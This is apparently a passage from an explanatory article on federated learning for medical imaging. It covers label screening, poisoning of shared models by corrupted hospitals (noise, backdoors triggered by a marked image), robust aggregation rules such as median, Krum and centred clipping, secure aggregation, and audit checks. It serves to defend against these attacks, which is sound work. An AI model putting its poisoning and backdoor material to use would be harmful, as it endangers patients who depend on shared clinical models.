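The organisers also compared each reference outline with the output of a strong existing model. The 240 cases with the lowest Dice scores, a fifth of the total, contained about 68 major errors, or 54.4% of them. A doctor rereading these cases would find a major error in 28% of them, compared with 10% of a random sample and 6% of the remaining cases.

Hospitals can screen for wrong outlines without sharing any scans. Each hospital downloads the model, uses it to score its own training cases, and asks a doctor to review the lowest-scoring fifth. The doctor should also check a random sample of the remaining cases, because in the FeTS data those still contained 57 of the 125 errors. The model should not have been trained on the cases it screens, because it may then have memorised their wrong outlines.

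About 172 of the 240 low-scoring cases had no major error. Dice can be low because the model fails on an unusual tumour, or because the tumour is so small that a slight difference removes much of the overlap. Automatically deleting the lowest fifth would discard about 172 usable cases to remove 68 bad ones, probably including many of the rare tumours most needed for training. The doctor should correct wrong labels and keep valid cases, even when their scores are very low.

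### What a corrupted site could do

A dishonest hospital, or an intruder who controls an honest hospital's computers, could alter the hospital's training data or the update it sends to the server. Researchers call this poisoning. According to *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, altered updates have done more damage in experiments than altered data. The attacker may want to make the model worse for everyone or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an image contains a particular mark.

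In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) simulated four centres training a shared model to turn MRI scans of the head into artificial CT scans for planning radiotherapy. They mixed random noise into one centre's training images and tested the model at a fifth centre. They compared FedAvg, with FedProx's penalty during local training, to a version in which the server takes the median of each parameter. The table gives the average error at the fifth centre in Hounsfield units, the density scale of CT, on which air is −1,000 and water is 0.

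| Corrupted centre | Patients | 10% noise, averaging | 10% noise, median | 100% noise, averaging | 100% noise, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 111 | 111 | 192 | 115 |
| B | 14 | 104 | 108 | 223 | 111 |
| C | 21 | 119 | 109 | 624 | 124 |
| D | 29 | 121 | 109 | 787 | 131 |
| None | – | 107 | 109 | 107 | 109 |

When one centre trained on pure noise, averaging produced a useless model, and the damage was greatest when that centre was one of the two largest. Using the median instead prevented most of the damage, but with centre D corrupted, the error at centre C was still about 30 units higher than without corruption.

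Mild noise was harder to deal with. The median helped when C or D was corrupted, but made little difference or did slightly worse when A or B was. Raggio and colleagues suggest that 10% noise may look much like the ordinary differences between centres. Small, consistent errors could still matter in radiotherapy, because the dose is calculated from the CT values and routine checks are mostly for implausible anatomy. Random noise is a crude form of corruption, so the experiment is better evidence about a faulty scanner or a software error than about a skilled attacker.

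Backdoors can be harder to notice because the model may work normally on ordinary images. *Secure yet fragile* used small medical benchmark images and found that a backdoor in a FedAvg model worked on up to 99.9% of marked images in one tissue dataset and 100% in another. FedBN and FedProx gave only partial protection on some datasets.

*A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, a study of e-health data, reports that accuracy fell from 94–95% to 75–85% when 20% of participants were malicious. However, the paper states that its attack success rates were "adjusted to scientifically realistic values", so its figures are poor evidence of how much damage to expect.

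In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that experiments often overstate the danger. They studied federations of many devices, where the server picks a few participants at random in each round. If it picks a tenth of them, a given device has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five particular rounds in a row. Hospitals cannot rely on this protection because they usually all take part in every round. Few federations have a technical defence either. Of the 14 software platforms that Chen and colleagues compared, only three listed a defence against corrupted updates.

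It is unclear whether anyone has deliberately poisoned a real hospital federation. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, describes eight possible attacks and says they are "not documented incidents". In one, a compromised institution makes a shared pathology model misclassify a rare cancer. Abtahi estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, that discovery would take more than a year. Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) also stresses that the paper does not claim health care is under attack. Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, in *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, promise health care examples based on documented incidents, academic research or industry reports, but their abstract identifies no hospital.

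### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme updates cannot move very far. Suppose seven hospitals return these values for one parameter:

0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1 and 4.0.

The average is 10.0/7 = 1.43, although six of the seven values are close to 1.

- The **median** is the middle value, 1.0. The server usually takes it separately for each parameter. The geometric median is a related rule that treats the whole update as one point and minimises the total distance to all the updates.
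- The **trimmed mean** drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 5.1/5 = 1.02.
- **Krum** selects the update that lies closest to its neighbours. With n sites, of which up to q may be corrupted, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − q − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. With n = 7 and q = 1, the total is 0.015 for an update of 1.0 and about 35 for the update of 4.0, so Krum returns 1.0.

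If the 4.0 update is corrupted, all three rules work well. The six honest updates average exactly 1.0, and all three rules would give the same results if the corrupted value were four million.

These rules need an honest majority. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, define robustness by the condition

distance from the result to the honest average ≤ ρ × largest distance from an honest update to the honest average.

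A smaller ρ means better protection. No rule can satisfy the condition if the share of corrupted sites, δ, is one half or more. Below one half, ρ must be at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. With one corrupted hospital in seven, ρ is at least 0.2. Some rules need more than an honest majority. Raggio and colleagues did not test Krum, for example, because it requires more than the four sites they had.

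The condition also shows why non-IID data are a problem, because the error it permits is proportional to the distance between the honest updates. This error is small when honest hospitals send values between 0.9 and 1.1, but much larger when their patients, scanners or labels differ.

### Why an unusual hospital looks like a corrupted one

Now suppose the 4.0 comes from an honest specialist hospital whose patients are unlike the others'. With equal weights, the right answer is 1.43, not the median of 1.0. In this example the median stays the same whatever the seventh hospital sends, so the specialist has no influence on this parameter.

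A better rule for combining updates cannot fully solve this, because the server cannot always distinguish a corrupted update from an honest but unusual one. If six hospitals send 0, one sends 1, and one of the seven updates is corrupted, the right answer depends on which one. If the 1 is corrupted, the right answer is 0. If one of the 0s is corrupted, it is 1/6, the average of the six honest updates. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so no rule can give the right answer in both. If the unusual hospital had sent 10 instead of 1, the two possible answers would be ten times as far apart.

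Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turn this argument into a general limit ("Byzantine" participants are those that may send anything). If ζ² is the average squared distance between the honest sites' gradients and their mean, the worst-case error is at least proportional to δζ², however long training lasts. They also describe an exception, which does not cover concept shift. If one model can fit every honest site's data, the honest gradients all shrink towards zero as training proceeds, and a corrupted update stands out.

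Robust rules can do harm even when every participant is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a network with 20 honest participants on handwritten digits, using data with fewer examples of each successive digit. The table gives test accuracy.

| Rule | IID data | Non-IID data | Non-IID data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
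| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

On non-IID data, models trained with Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. In a hospital federation, the classes they missed would be the rare diseases. Most of this failure doesn't show in their accuracies of 80% to 90%, presumably because the test images were mostly of common digits too.

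Bucketing reduces the problem by making the updates more alike. The server averages the updates in small random groups, then applies a robust rule to the averages. With groups of size s, the variance between honest groups falls by a factor of s, but the share of corrupted inputs can rise by the same factor. In the seven-hospital example, pairing turns one corrupted update in seven into one corrupted group in four.

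Bucketing works best when many sites differ moderately, and it would not help the lone specialist here. The group containing 4.0 always has the highest average, so taking the median of the group averages discards it. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) also notes that bucketing is not guaranteed to make the updates more alike in every round. It proposes averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead, which estimated the average of the honest updates more accurately in its experiments.

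Without bucketing, centred clipping was the only robust rule in the table that matched averaging. It limits how far each update can pull the result from a reference value. With a reference of 1.0 and a limit of 0.5, the update of 4.0 counts as 1.5 and the result is 7.5/7 = 1.07. The specialist keeps a little influence, but an attacker would too. The right limit depends on how much honest hospitals differ.

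### When plain averaging handles wrong labels better

A hospital with wrong labels does less damage than one that can send arbitrary updates, because it still trains the model as agreed, and in many models even completely wrong labels can change the gradient only by a limited amount. Peng and colleagues show that when labels are wrong in this way and the hospitals' data differ enough, plain averaging can beat the robust aggregation rules.

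In a test with ten participants, one had wrong labels. When every participant held a random sample of handwritten digits, averaging was clearly the worst rule for the simplest model. When all the examples of each digit belonged to a single participant, averaging was the best rule, and the trimmed mean failed completely in the tests with neural networks. With that split, dropping an extreme update can remove the only information about a digit.

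Real hospitals rarely differ that much, and nobody has repeated this comparison on medical images in the same form. Still, the comparison suggests that a federation of known hospitals, where labelling mistakes are more likely than sabotage, should not switch to the median by default. It could train with the average and calculate the median only to check for unusual updates. If the two differed as much as 1.43 and 1.0, someone would investigate the seventh hospital while its patients' data stayed in training.

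### Newer methods

Recent work has not removed the conflict. *ProDiGy* (2025) is based on the observation that corrupted updates become harder to distinguish from honest ones as the sites' data diverge. It gives each site a reliability score based partly on how close its update is to others. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that centred clipping can give biased results when the data differ strongly and many updates are outliers. Its replacement stops increasing the penalty beyond a certain distance, so a very distant update has no influence. This protects well against corruption, but a specialist hospital with a distant update would also lose its influence. *LEAN* (2026), a method for participants with unreliable connections, does not address the conflict because it assumes that everyone is honest.

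Another approach is for hospitals with different patient data to share only part of the model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) applies robust aggregation only to the layers that extract features, while each site keeps its own final layer, much as in FedPer. In the paper's analysis, this removes the error that would otherwise remain because one model cannot fit every site, provided the honest sites can use the same features. If a specialist hospital needs features that no other hospital uses, its updates to the shared layers will still look unusual.

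Tests of robust aggregation on medical data mostly measure how well it resists corrupted updates, rather than whether it harms hospitals with unusual data. *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging* (2022) describes a method that gives less weight to updates far from the others, and reports that it resists corruption better than competing methods on chest X-rays and skin lesion images. A convincing test for hospitals would include one corrupted site and one honest specialist hospital in the same federation, then report the results for the specialist hospital's patients.

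### Secure aggregation

All these rules require each hospital's individual update, which may reveal something about its patients. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates by adding random numbers, called masks, that cancel in the total. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to add 0.50, 0.40 and 0.90. Each pair agrees on a secret mask, which one hospital adds and the other subtracts. The masks are 7 for A and B, −3 for A and C, and 5 for B and C.

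A sends 0.50 + 7 − 3 = 4.50

B sends 0.40 − 7 + 5 = −1.60

C sends 0.90 + 3 − 5 = −1.10

The server adds the three numbers and gets 1.80, the correct total, without learning any hospital's value. Real systems draw the masks from a very large range, so a masked number by itself reveals nothing. For a weighted average, each hospital first multiplies its parameters by its number of cases.

Raggio and colleagues tested how well secure aggregation protects patients' privacy. Without it, someone with access to the server could tell whether a given scan had been in a centre's training data, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. Secure aggregation lowered the AUC to between 0.23 and 0.56, and the artificial CT scans stayed about as accurate. The researchers describe these AUCs as close to random guessing, but an attacker could turn an AUC of 0.23 into 0.77 by reversing the scores. The 0.23 came from a centre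 with only 15 patients, so it may be due to chance.

Secure aggregation does not protect against corrupted updates and makes them harder to find. A server that receives only the total of 10.0 from seven hospitals cannot distinguish one hospital sending 4.0 from all of them sending about 1.43. It also cannot compute a median or run Krum. Raggio and colleagues recommend secure aggregation and the median as complementary defences, but they tested the two separately, and the standard versions do not work together. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) is one attempt to combine privacy and robustness when the sites' data differ.

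A simpler compromise is to use secure aggregation within small groups of hospitals and compare the group totals. This shows which group contains an unusual update but not which hospital sent it. Larger groups give more privacy but make it harder to trace an unusual update to a hospital.

### Checks that hospitals can run

In **local validation**, each hospital scores the shared model on its own patients in every round. The software for the FeTS challenge did this scoring before local training and returned the scores with the update. If scores suddenly fall at most hospitals, the server can restore the previous model and look for the cause. If they fall at only one, that hospital may have changed a scanner or its data preparation. A dishonest hospital could report false scores, so the server should not rely on any single report.

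**Site audits** check the data directly for mistakes. The hospital can review a random sample of its labels in addition to the low-Dice review. A random sample of 50 cases has a 99.5% chance of including at least one error if 10% of labels are wrong, but only a 39% chance if 1% are wrong, so a clean sample does not rule out a small number of altered cases. The audit should also cover units, image orientation and the code that assigns labels, since one programming mistake can affect every case at a site. Abtahi suggests recording which hospital's local model most often disagrees with the others, but nobody has validated this in practice.

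**Removing one site at a time** shows how each hospital affects the result. The federation retrains the model without one hospital, then compares the scores at every hospital, including the one left out.

| After removing a hospital | Possible explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise at nearly every other hospital | Wrong labels, a software fault or corruption | Audit the removed hospital |
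| Scores fall only for the removed hospital's patients | Unusual but valid patients | Keep the hospital and consider a personalised model |
| Scores for a rare disease fall at several hospitals | The removed hospital supplies cases that the others lack | Keep the hospital and look for more such cases |
| Scores rise elsewhere but fall at the removed hospital | Different labelling, or the same mistakes in its training and test data | Compare labels on a shared set of cases |

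Some differences will be due to chance, and repeating the full run with different random seeds shows how large those are. A first check that needs less computation than retraining is to recalculate the average for a few rounds, leaving out each hospital in turn. Under secure aggregation, however, subtracting the total without a hospital from the total with it reveals that hospital's update, so the hospitals should agree in advance when to allow this check.

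None of these score comparisons will reliably reveal a backdoor, because the model can behave normally on every ordinary test patient. The federation also needs secure logins, records of who changed the data and software, and a log of which sites contributed to each round. Excluding a corrupted site from future rounds does not remove what the model has already learned from it. The server should keep earlier versions of the shared model so the remaining hospitals can restart from one that predates the corruption.
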